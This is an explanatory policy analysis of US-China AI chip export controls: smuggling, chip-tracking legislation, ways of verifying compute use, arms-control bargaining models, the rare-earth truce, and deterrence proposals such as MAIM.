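Nobody has measured how many chips are smuggled into China in total. ChinaTalk's simulation implies that smuggled chips provide about 16% of the compute available to China. Other figures cover only what investigators found. Transformer cites a 2025 *Financial Times* investigation that found $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle chips worth billions of dollars, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The office of Senator Mike Rounds refers to reports of at least eight smuggling networks, each with transactions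 above $100 million (*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*). These figures can't be added because they cover different periods and may include the same chips.

In October 2026 Nvidia told *MIT Technology Review* that the diversion found by authorities and journalists was insignificant compared with the capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). But the amount found is a minimum. It may reflect how hard people have looked more than how much is missing, and Transformer describes the Commerce Department bureau that enforces the controls as extremely short of resources. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls smuggling reportedly widespread and apparently growing. Existing checks evidently catch some very large shipments, but often only after the chips have arrived.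 Prosecutors can then punish the smugglers, but the buyer keeps the chips.

Congress has responded with two bills. One, which the Senate passed in May 2026 and sent to the House, would give whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines resulting from their information. The other, the Chip Security Act, would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI chips and to tell the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*). Chipmakers could comply through site inspections, sworn statements from customers or signals from the chips. Infobae, citing *MIT Technology Review*, describes signals as the hardest of these to evade and reports that a Washington research centre also found them the cheapest.

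Members of Congress introduced the Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could meet the requirements, though they never put this in writing. Support grew in November after reports about Megaspeed, a Singapore customer of Nvidia. Megaspeed is under US criminal investigation for alleged smuggling and says it complies with export law. By November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Act, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it (The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026)).

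Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December 2026 the chair of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to put the Act into the final defence package. Congress still had to pass the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. If the Act becomes law, it will shorten the time it takes to detect chips that leave their declared location, but it will not let anyone switch them off. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would make each advanced chip confirm a licence before it could connect.

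### Who uses the chips, and what do they compute?

A location check can confirm that a chip is still in Malaysia, where its owner said it would be, but it can't show whether a customer in Shanghai is renting it. The best source of information about rented chips is the cloud provider. Providers already record which chips each customer used and for how long, for billing, and they can also ask who owns the customer and what the work is for. But a provider sees only its own customers, so someone who wants a lot of compute can split the work among several providers and place a modest order with each. If the recipient runs the chips in its own data centre, the supplier gets no such records unless the recipient hands them over, and must otherwise rely on sworn statements, inspections and whistleblowers.

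Finding out what a chip is computing is harder still. Training draws high, fairly steady power for weeks, but so do climate simulations. Software that also monitors network traffic and processor activity identifies training more reliably. Ansari cites an experiment in which such software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. The users in that experiment were not trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the software's accuracy with users who are.

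Attestation would provide stronger evidence. The chip runs a program in a sealed part of its hardware that the owner cannot read or alter, then signs a statement of what it ran. A supplier could use the statement to confirm that a certain program had run, and would not need to see the data. The H100 has such hardware, but Ansari reported in April 2026 that it did not yet work across many chips at once, which training a large model requires. Earlier secure hardware from other companies has also repeatedly turned out to have flaws.

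Another approach is to audit computing time. The operator declares what every chip did, and inspectors check that the declared work fills the available hours. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the work inspectors confirm accounts for 95% of those hours, the remaining 360,000 chip-hours equal 500 chips running all month. That is too little to train a leading model but may be more than enough to design a weapon.

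Inspectors can confirm the declared work by re-running part of it. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals, together with a record of the data used between them. An inspector picks some of the intervals at random, repeats the training from one copy to the next, and compares the results. If a tenth of the intervals are false and every false one fails the comparison, checking 20 gives an 88% chance of finding at least one. Finding a place to do this is difficult because the inspector needs the developer's code, data and partly trained model, so both states would have to trust the data centre that repeats the work. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order", and no such centre exists.

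Re-running is also better for checking limits on quantity than limits on purpose. It can show that a run used no more computation than the developer declared, but not whether a model that recognises vehicles in satellite photographs will count lorries for a retailer or tanks for an army. As Chatham House points out, however, developers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips. A recipient could therefore keep to an agreed number of chips or operations and still build the model that the limit was meant to prevent.

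### What happened to the model?

Once training ends, the supplier needs to keep track of the model's weights, which are stored as a file. Scher and Thiergart suggest that secure hardware could help here too, by confirming that the model a government tests is the same one a developer trained or put into use, while keeping the weights secret. They also propose guarding the data centre so tightly that the weights never leave, and monitoring how people use the model inside. Both ideas need the recipient's cooperation from before training begins. If somebody has already copied the weights, no inspection can prove that all the copies are gone, because a copy could be on any storage device in the country.

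This affects the timing of every other check. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that if inspectors discover a forbidden training run after the model has been trained and copied, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning. In the compliance condition, the lasting gain has then already reached its full size when the lag ends. Checks on training therefore have to work during the run, which means within weeks or months.

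### Why states refuse inspections

These limits are mostly technical, and more access would remove many of them. An inspector who could enter any building, read any code and interview any engineer would probably find serious cheating quickly. States rarely allow this. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that even a state that intends to comply may refuse, because inspectors would also see things that would help an enemy, though the usual explanation for refusal is that the state intends to cheat.

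Coe and Vaynman model two states, one of which might arm in secret while the other monitors it. Let q be the chance in each period that secret arming succeeds, and r the chance that the monitoring state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. Let V be what the deal saves both states together compared with an arms race or war, G what the cheater gains from being newly armed instead of being caught and punished, and c the cost of trying. With d again as the weight on the next period, a deal without inspections is possible when

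**d[q + r(1 − q)]V ≥ dqG − c.**

The left side is the most the cheater can expect to lose, since the deal ends if the arming succeeds or if the other state detects it. The right side is what it can expect to gain. For illustration, suppose d = 0.9, q = 0.2, V = 2, G = 8 and c = 0.2. The deal then works if r is at least 61%. If satellites and spies would detect only 40% of attempts, the monitoring state needs inspections to raise that to at least 61%.

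That is the transparency requirement. Inspections must also meet a security requirement, which is that the inspectors must not learn so much that their government would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal. If 61% detection requires inspections that reveal more than this, no level of inspection meets both requirements. If inspections revealed nothing else of value, the two states could always find a level that worked, however tempting it was to cheat.

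The first of the three cases is Iraq between the 1991 Gulf War and the 2003 American invasion. Iraq had ended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the security service that both hid the programmes and protected Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. In recordings that American forces later captured, Saddam and senior officials worry that inspections threaten the regime's security. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

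Between the two world wars, the naval powers limited large warships by treaty without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the dockyard. They reached no such agreement on armies or air forces, where a treaty would have required inspectors. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how small its stocks of war material were, which might have led France to doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

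The last case is the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union mostly limited weapons that satellites could count. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was an exception, because these missiles moved on trucks and satellites were not enough. The United States at first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but then decided against them because they would have let Soviet inspectors into its most sensitive factories. The final treaty allowed narrower inspections. At one missile factory, inspectors used a sensor to check whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type, without learning the details of the permitted missiles.

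The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but they don't show that the trade-off caused every failure, and Coe and Vaynman chose them themselves. The evidence from Iraq is the strongest, since a government with no weapons to hide suffered enormously for resisting inspections. The 1987 case may be the most useful for AI. The negotiators succeeded by narrowing what they needed to check and building a device that checked only that.

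### Which technologies can states inspect safely?

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, political scientists whose work Daley applies to AI, explain the difference with two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on how the technology looks, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need more access to detect cheating when distinguishability is low, and that access reveals more about other things when integration is high.

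Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed category over time, which gave them 29 cases:

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **High distinguishability** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles after 1970. States reached agreements with few problems of verification. | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and artillery. States often reached agreements, but relied on their own intelligence or restricted the inspections. |
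| **Low distinguishability** | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. States reached some agreements, through intrusive inspections or narrow bans. | 5 cases: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970. Almost every attempt failed. |

The one agreement in the last group is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. Nuclear technology shows how much integration matters. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors need to see inside. States let them in because nuclear plants are not closely integrated with the rest of the armed forces, so inspecting one reveals little about other military activities.

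The United States and the Soviet Union failed to freeze their missile forces in 1964 but agreed on limits in the 1970s. Two papers co-written by Vaynman explain this differently. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe credit a change in the rockets. In the early 1960s Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, but by 1971 missiles were in underground silos and space rockets had become larger and visibly different. If Coe and Vaynman are right, better sensors could in time make limits on AI chips possible too. But if the change in the rockets mattered more, sensors may do little good until military AI hardware looks or works differently from civilian hardware.

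AI chips are not among the 24 technologies, because Vaynman and Volpe left out components such as microprocessors. They expect military uses of AI in general to fall into the worst group, which seems right for a promise about how the recipient uses chips. The same chip can serve a bank and an intelligence agency on the same day, and an inspection close enough to tell which would reveal a great deal about both. A promise about the number or location of chips is easier to check, because the inspector only needs to recognise AI chips and count them, not tell military from civilian use. Such a promise is more like a limit on warships than a limit on cyber weapons.

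Remote access lies between these. The computations are no easier to tell apart, but the provider owns the building and already has usage records. Checking exposes only the work that the customer chose to send abroad, and a sensible government would keep its most secret work at home. Weights are the worst case on both dimensions. A file has no size, heat or location that an observer could use to identify its purpose, the same file can serve military and civilian users, and a search for copies could extend to any part of the armed forces or the economy.

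### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley argues that better technology can worsen the trade-off in AI, although Coe and Vaynman list better sensors among the things that should ease it, along with trusted third-party inspectors and more open societies. Daley's example is an agreement between the United States and China to declare every training run above a certain size and let the other side monitor it. AI systems that analyse the monitoring data would get better at spotting undeclared runs, but also at working out other things, such as how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable its chips are and how fast the country could redirect them in a crisis. The monitored state therefore has to consider what future systems might find in data it hands over today.

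Daley describes a loop in which fear of exposure leads a state to restrict what it shares, leaving more doubt about whether it complies. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of exposure. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Both numbers reflected how much doubt each government would tolerate, rather than seismology. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

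Coe and Vaynman's two requirements help to show when better monitoring could backfire, as Daley argues. Better analysis reduces the access that inspectors need to detect cheating, but it also reduces the access that the inspected state can safely give, because each piece of data reveals more. Agreement becomes easier if the first effect is larger and harder if the second is. Better satellites mostly help, because they need no one's permission and the state they watch can do little about them. Better analysis of data that a state hands over voluntarily is more likely to do harm. Daley does not measure either effect, so the argument shows that better monitoring could backfire but not that it usually would.

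Daley's remedy, which he calls filterability, is a monitoring system that reveals only whether a state is complying and lets the inspected state confirm what the system collected and kept. The sensor of 1987 did this for missiles. For AI, researchers have measured and reduced information leakage in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach would work across a whole agreement against a hostile government.

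### How soon must cheating be found?

Cost also limits monitoring, and the time available to respond to a violation may shrink while an agreement is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models both for an agreement in which two rivals stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. One country leads by six months. If the follower secretly resumes work on capabilities, the leader has to find out before the follower overtakes it. At the start of the pause, overtaking would take 12 months.

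The payoffs have the same order as in the prisoner's dilemma, with T for successful cheating, C for mutual restraint and P for an open race. Suppose monitoring would produce n findings a month on average if a country were cheating, and that a response is useful only within a window of w months. The chance of catching a cheater in time is then 1 − e^(−nw). A cheater who is caught gets P, and one who isn't gets T. Compliance is at least as good as that gamble when n is at least ln[(T − P)/(C − P)]/w. But each country also pays for monitoring, at a cost of u for each unit of n, and will not pay more than it gains from the agreement, C − P. An agreement is therefore possible only when

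**ln[(T − P)/(C − P)]/w ≤ (C − P)/u.**

Gan sets T at 3.2, C at 2.5, P at 1 and u at 27. With these values, the condition holds as long as the window is at least 6.9 months. The window shrinks even if both countries comply, because they keep adding chips during the pause and a secret programme that starts later can use more of them. It falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year, 6.9 after 18.9 months and 5.7 after two years. Once the window is shorter than 6.9 months, the burden of monitoring well enough to deter cheating outweighs the agreement's value to either country.

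The agreement lasts longer, until month 25.5, if the countries also commit to the same amount of safety research and verify it, because this makes restraint safer and so more valuable. If instead monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts until month 31.8. By then, too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a cheater to overtake before it ends, and the model no longer applies. The agreement ends earlier, in month 10.9, if the leader needs two months to restart its own programme after discovering cheating. If monitoring costs twice as much, no agreement is possible.

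In this model, a 32% chance of catching a cheater in time is enough to deter cheating, because the cheater has a lot to lose. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, so a government that worries about a rival's recklessness or miscalculation would want a much higher chance of detection.

The dates follow from Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, assumed that compute doubles every six months, and set the leader's window at 12 months. The follower's 6-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The results are sensitive to these choices. If compute doubles every three months, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9. It cannot begin at all if the follower has as much compute as the leader. Monitoring in the model never produces a false alarm.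 Its only cost is money, so the model leaves out the exposure that worries Coe and Vaynman.

The model also describes a pause in development rather than a transfer, but its idea of a deadline still applies. A supplier has to discover cheating while it can still respond usefully, and the time available may shorten as the recipient gains compute. A sale of chips could shorten it directly by adding to the compute available to a secret programme. A supplier that expects this needs checks that become faster over the life of the bargain, even if the recipient has complied fully so far.

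The dates would probably be earlier for a transfer, because a cheater in Gan's model keeps nothing once the other country responds, while a recipient of chips or weights usually keeps something. If a discovered cheater kept a lasting gain of 0.5 on Gan's scale, the shortest workable window would rise from 6.9 months to about 9.6, and the agreement would last until about month 8 or 9 instead of month 18.9. With a lasting gain of 1.5, P + A would equal C, and no amount of monitoring would deter cheating.

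## Can the threat of retaliation keep a bargain in place?

When cheating is slow to detect or brings a large, lasting gain, the victim can offset these advantages by making the cheater worse off afterwards. But this protects a bargain only if the other side expects the punishment before deciding whether to cheat.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, summarizes the literature on deterrence as seven conditions for a threat to work. There must be a line that both sides understand, the threatening state must be able to see when the other crosses it, and the unwanted act must be impossible without crossing it. The threatening state must have the means and the will to respond. The harm from the response must outweigh the gain from the act, and the other side's leaders must take such harms and gains into account.

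To keep a trade bargain in place, retaliation must be quick, because the cheater collects T until it begins. It must harm the target more than the target gains by cheating, but the retaliating state must be able to bear its own losses, or the target won't believe the threat. It must also stop when compliance returns, since a state that expects punishment either way may as well keep cheating. Doubt about whether retaliation will come weakens even a severe threat. If a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival will retaliate, and judges risks by their expected value, a penalty of 2 deters it no more than a certain penalty of 1.

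### The exchange of autumn 2025

In April 2025 China answered President Trump's tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare earths. Its shipments of magnets to the United States fell to 46 tonnes in May, then recovered to 619 tonnes in July after Beijing agreed to normalise exports, according to Bloomberg Government's *China’s Magnet Exports to US Hit Six-Month High After Truce* (2025). The shortage hurt quickly because factories kept small stocks. *Divide and Rule?* (Evenett, 2026), a study of Chinese customs data, notes that some manufacturers held about a week's supply of magnets and that Suzuki stopped making one model in Japan.

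The next dispute began when the US expanded the reach of the Entity List, the Commerce Department's blacklist of foreign organisations. On 30 September 2025 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) published the "affiliates rule", which automatically extended the list's restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed ones. The rule would have covered thousands of Chinese groups.

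Nine days later, on 9 October, China announced controls with a similarly long reach. From 1 December, a company outside China would have needed Chinese approval to export a magnet if Chinese heavy rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of its value, or if the manufacturer had used Chinese processing technology. Beijing planned to refuse most licences for military users. The United States threatened an additional 100% tariff in reply.

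On 30 October Trump and Xi Jinping met near Busan in South Korea, and each agreed to suspend his country's new measure for a year. China also promised general licences for rare earths and magnets. The whole exchange had taken a month. The German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi Summit* predicted that Beijing would conclude that "escalating to de-escalate" had worked, because it had forced a return to an understanding negotiators reached in Madrid about six weeks earlier.

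China got this result with controls that never took effect, and the spring shortages had probably made its threat easier to believe. But the 100% tariff never took effect either, and China had good reason to avoid it, so the episode doesn't show whose threat mattered more.

It was also an easy case. Each government had published its measure, so the other knew immediately what had happened and who was responsible. Each could reverse its measure by publishing another notice. None of this would be true if a recipient secretly moved imported chips to a weapons laboratory.

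### How far did rare-earth shipments recover?

Evenett compared China's magnet exports in the six months after the truce with those in the same months of the previous four years. Total exports were 25% above the four-year average, with exports to the European Union up 36% and exports to Japan up 50%. The United States, which had negotiated the truce, was the only major destination that received fewer magnets than in any of those four years.

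Other counts cover different periods but also show a shortfall. The Business Times' *China exports 20% fewer magnets to US despite trade truce* (2026) gives a monthly average of 479 tonnes for the first half of 2026, against 586 tonnes from 2022 to 2024. Silverado (2026), a research group in Washington, compared January to July 2026 with the same months of 2024.

| Chinese exports to the United States | Period | Change from earlier level | Source |
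|---|---|---|---|
| Magnets | November 2025 to April 2026 | −9% | Evenett |
| Magnets | January to June 2026 | −18% | The Business Times |
| Magnets | January to July 2026 | −16% | Silverado |
| Mixed or alloyed rare-earth metals | November 2025 to April 2026 | −60% | Evenett |
| Yttrium metal | November 2025 to April 2026 | −100% | Evenett |

Magnets have thus recovered much better than some of the specialised metals. In March 2026 Silverado (2026) cited reports that a yttrium shortage had temporarily stopped production at some aerospace suppliers. As late as November, an analysis from CSIS, a Washington think tank, put American rare-earth imports nearly 75% below their level before the restrictions, according to Newsroom America's *CSIS* (2026).

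It is less clear whether China broke the agreement. China had promised to issue licences, but the terms Evenett describes do not specify a tonnage. Weak demand could explain part of the shortfall, and monthly figures swing a lot. MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026) reports that magnet shipments to the United States fell 20% between July and August 2026, to 512 tonnes. Staff at the White House and the US trade office think China is not keeping to the American understanding of the deal, but Trump and other senior officials have been reluctant to press the point. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, called China's compliance "not perfect".

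A shortfall like this is hard to punish because, though it may be deliberate, it is too small and ambiguous to justify ending a truce that both governments want. MIRI calls the general tactic "salami slicing", in which a state moves towards a forbidden result in steps so small that no single one justifies a response.

China also left its April 2025 licence requirements in force, so the United States complied with the truce without getting full relief. This reduced the US payoff from complying (C in the compliance condition), which gave the United States less to lose by cheating. A lower C shortens the maximum detection lag at which the bargain still holds.

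### The threat of November 2026

Trump and Xi met three more times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. In Washington they extended the truce by two months, to 10 January 2027. They also agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to keep working to return rare-earth shipments to what the White House called "appropriate levels", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. On 9 November China extended the pause on its October 2025 controls to match the truce (The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)).

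An unwritten bargain had helped to sustain the truce. Washington held off on new technology restrictions while Chinese minerals kept flowing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department announced its licence requirement for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. American officials said it closed a loophole in existing rules. China's Commerce Ministry said it violated the two leaders' understandings and warned, "If the US persists, China will take countermeasures" (The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*). The ministry didn't say which countermeasures or when.

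Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. They agreed to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship, but China's published account of the meeting did not mention chip controls (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

China then had an easy way to retaliate. In December 2024 it had banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in response to the Biden administration's chip controls. It had suspended the ban after the Busan meeting, but the ban would return automatically if the suspension expired on 27 November 2026. On 24 November, Beijing extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) adds that a separate ban on exports to American military users stayed in place. On 25 November the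 United States announced plans for new tariffs on its main trading partners, including 20% on China. Beijing called for talks and reserved the right to respond.

The threat of retaliation had therefore not prevented the rule, and China had passed up its first good chance to retaliate. It may have held back because retaliating would have harmed its own interests. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that China badly needs to stop the spiral of export controls, and that Trump is Xi's "best option" for doing so. On this view, new mineral controls would have destroyed the truce and weakened the American most likely to resist further restrictions (NDTV).

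China may also have been waiting to see how strictly the United States would enforce the rule. That was not yet clear, because data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November, or until mid-February, to get licences. Both Chinese suspensions expire in January, and China can decide again then without having given up any leverage. If China does not retaliate then either, American officials will have better grounds for discounting its next threat.

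There is weak evidence that fear of China's reaction still restrained Washington a little. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump had reportedly put off tougher chip limits and told reporters that it made no sense to insult China just before a visit. That could reflect deterrence or simply courtesy before a summit.

### Whom to punish, and who decides

It is harder to know whom to retaliate against when a company breaks the rules. Megaspeed, for example, is suspected of smuggling chips, but that doesn't establish that the Chinese government arranged it. Washington responded by tightening controls on Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and on data centres that serve Chinese companies anywhere abroad. It could do this without proving who was responsible, but the controls also affected customers who had done nothing wrong, and Beijing took them as a breach of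 the truce. If each government believes it is responding to the other's violation, retaliation no longer encourages either to comply.

Governments also disagree internally. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, complained in November that Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department was too slow to restrict certain chips. The data-centre rule then came out at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. Guo Shan of Hutong Research, a consultancy, told CNA that China can see the infighting and doesn't know whom to talk to. A Chinese academic quoted in *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, attributed the rule partly to "departmental power struggles".

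These divisions make it harder for China to know whether retaliation would discipline or strengthen the officials who wrote a measure. They also make American promises less reliable. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and Trump can't fully control what Congress passes. One bill, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit expects Beijing to treat that as a "pretty big red line". In Trivium China's September 2026 podcast *Nobody Knows Where the Line Is, and That's the Problem*, former White House official Evan Medeiros describes the relationship as an unstable equilibrium in which the two sides have been testing each other's limits.

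### How leverage erodes

A threat to withhold a good also gives the target a reason to stop depending on the supplier. In a US-China Business Council survey of 134 American companies, 29% said they had begun switching to suppliers outside China, and another 47% were looking but had not found workable alternatives (Realtid's *Trots avtal*). In November 2026 Trump said the United States would have everything it needed within ten months (NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit*). That looks optimistic, since CSIS expects new capacity to take years (*Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*).

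Herndon, in *The Rare Earth Pause*, predicted in late 2025 that China's rare-earth threat would have much less force by November 2026. China didn't carry out the threat that month, so nobody knows exactly how much damage it would have done, but China still dominated magnet production. Its position varies by mineral. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium but only 36% of mined antimony, so American buyers should find Chinese antimony easier to replace.

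American leverage over chips is weakening too, partly by Beijing's choice. According to Trivium China's *Doing Their Own Work Well*, Chinese authorities told new data centres with any state funding in November 2025 to use only domestic AI chips. After the new American rule, Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong said that China's priority was to stop relying on American technology within two to three years. Each time the United States uses chip controls, it gives China more reason to do so, which makes the threat of further controls weaker.

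Erosion of the penalty matters most when the cheater keeps what it gained. The affiliates rule hurt China only while it was in force, so suspending it ended the harm. A copied model remains useful whatever the victim does next, while the penalty may fade. In the textbook example, with d = 0.9 and a penalty of 2 against a lasting gain of 2, the tolerable lag falls from 6.6 quarters to 3.3 if the penalty loses half its force every year as the cheater finds substitutes.

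### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

A state can also respond to a rival's lasting gain by destroying it. Deterrence theorists call this denial because it makes the forbidden act fail, whereas punishment harms the violator in some other way. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, applies the idea to the race for superintelligence.

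Like *The Manhattan Trap*, the proposal starts from the fear that a rival's project will end in decisive defeat or loss of control. Either would threaten a state's survival, so the state would try to disable the project before it is finished. It could start by secretly corrupting training runs, then move to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres or threaten other targets. Each government knows the other would do this, so neither openly bids for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They also expect the threat to help a state demand inspections.

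It is hard to set a red line for retaliation and to tell when a rival has crossed it. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, which he thinks would take months to produce a superintelligence and would be visible enough to disrupt. MIRI replies that the process might move too fast for a response, and that waiting until then leaves almost no margin for error. An earlier line would be hard to define because models improve across many skills at once, and even developers struggle to predict what their next model will do. A foreign government would have to judge a rival's progress through espionage. Inspections would help, but MIRI notes that relying on them is circular, because the threat is supposed to secure the inspections and a state can't reliably tell when to carry out the threat without them.

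Sabotage may also fail to destroy enough. Developers can restart training from the last good copy they saved. MIRI estimates that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, hit only about 11% of those it could have reached. AI chips are spread over many sites with different hardware and operators. The essay gives a first-hand account of war games in which the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects, slowing them but never stopping them. The sample of simulations is small, but the results fit the technical argument. A state that expects world dominance, or fears subjugation, probably won't give up because of a delay.

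Doing more damage would require methods that are harder to threaten credibly. Mazarr argues in the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if better cyber defences made sabotage ineffective, deterrence would rest on missile strikes alone and become dangerously unstable.

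Mazarr's objection to the Cold War comparison is the most damaging because it concerns the proposal's logic, not its current feasibility. Nuclear deterrence depended on each side's ability to strike back after an attack, which removed the incentive to strike first. MAIM rewards striking first, on uncertain evidence, before the rival's project is finished. Each government would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia", and could start a war by misreading a training run.

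Supporters can answer some of this. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that states can improve both how well they can see rival projects and their ability to sabotage them. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a defence of MAIM in AI Frontiers, argues that states already have a strong incentive to threaten sabotage. That incentive makes threats likely, but not necessarily stabilising.

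Mazarr doubts that any single moment would justify an attack, because superintelligence may arrive in many small and uneven steps. He proposes that the two countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each hides, disperses and hardens its own. Those defences would protect a state against a first strike, but they would also weaken the threat of sabotage against a state that had secretly broken an agreement.

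Even if MAIM could work against a bid for superintelligence, it would do little to enforce an ordinary chip bargain. Few governments would believe that a rival would bomb a data centre because an army was using some civilian chips to analyse satellite photographs. MIRI instead proposes drawing the red line much earlier, at advanced chip production or the concentration of chips in large data centres, where monitoring is easier. That would give the threat a clearer trigger but also delay harmless uses of AI that need the same chips.

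## Can rivals trade AI chips?

MIRI would draw its red line at chips because governments can monitor them more easily than models. For the same reason, a seller can attach conditions to them. It can count the chips it ships, limit their number and hold back its newest designs. But the seller cannot take chips back after delivery, and they may work for years in civilian or military use.

In December 2025, the United States agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 chip to China under certain conditions. Eleven months later, Nvidia had stopped shipping it, and hundreds of thousands of the chips were reportedly sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let them into the mainland.

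### How long does a chip stay useful?

A chip's useful life depends on what it is used for. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimates that developers have trained frontier models on each recent generation of chips for about four years. The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which also includes the older H100. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still ran mainly on Hopper chips, although the newer Blackwell generation was replacing them. Developers may train frontier models on future chips for less time, because Nvidia now releases a new generation roughly every year.

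Less demanding work can use fewer, older chips. In December 2026 the broadcaster CNBC reported that Chang Guang, a Chinese satellite company, had trained an image-analysis model on 16 Nvidia A800 chips. CNBC linked the company's satellite technology to Iranian surveillance of American bases, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia chief acknowledges chip smuggling to China*. Nvidia has not sold the A800 since 2023, and it is unclear when these 16 were bought. Limiting the number of chips can slow the training of a leading model, but it does almost nothing to prevent military uses that need so few.

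### The conditions of sale

President Trump announced the policy on 8 December 2025. The H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed to comply with earlier export limits. American officials seem to have concluded that selling the H200 while withholding Blackwell could slow China's effort to develop its own chips without giving up the American lead, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

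The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. Until then, the bureau had refused licences by default. It now considers each application on its merits if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can read stored numbers, is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800. Blackwell's flagship, the B300, has about 60,000 and remains off limits.

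These limits apply to each chip, but a buyer can make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, so the limit on quantity matters more. The total processing power of a product exported to China and Macau may not exceed half the total sold to American customers since the product went on sale. If American customers had bought a million H200s, China and Macau together could receive up to 500,000. The exporter must also certify that the sales will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from American customers.

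Before each shipment, an independent American laboratory must test a sample to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the licence application states. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons use, and must list any remote users from China and several other countries. A buyer that rents out the chips must promise not to transfer model weights trained on those chips to undisclosed users without American permission.

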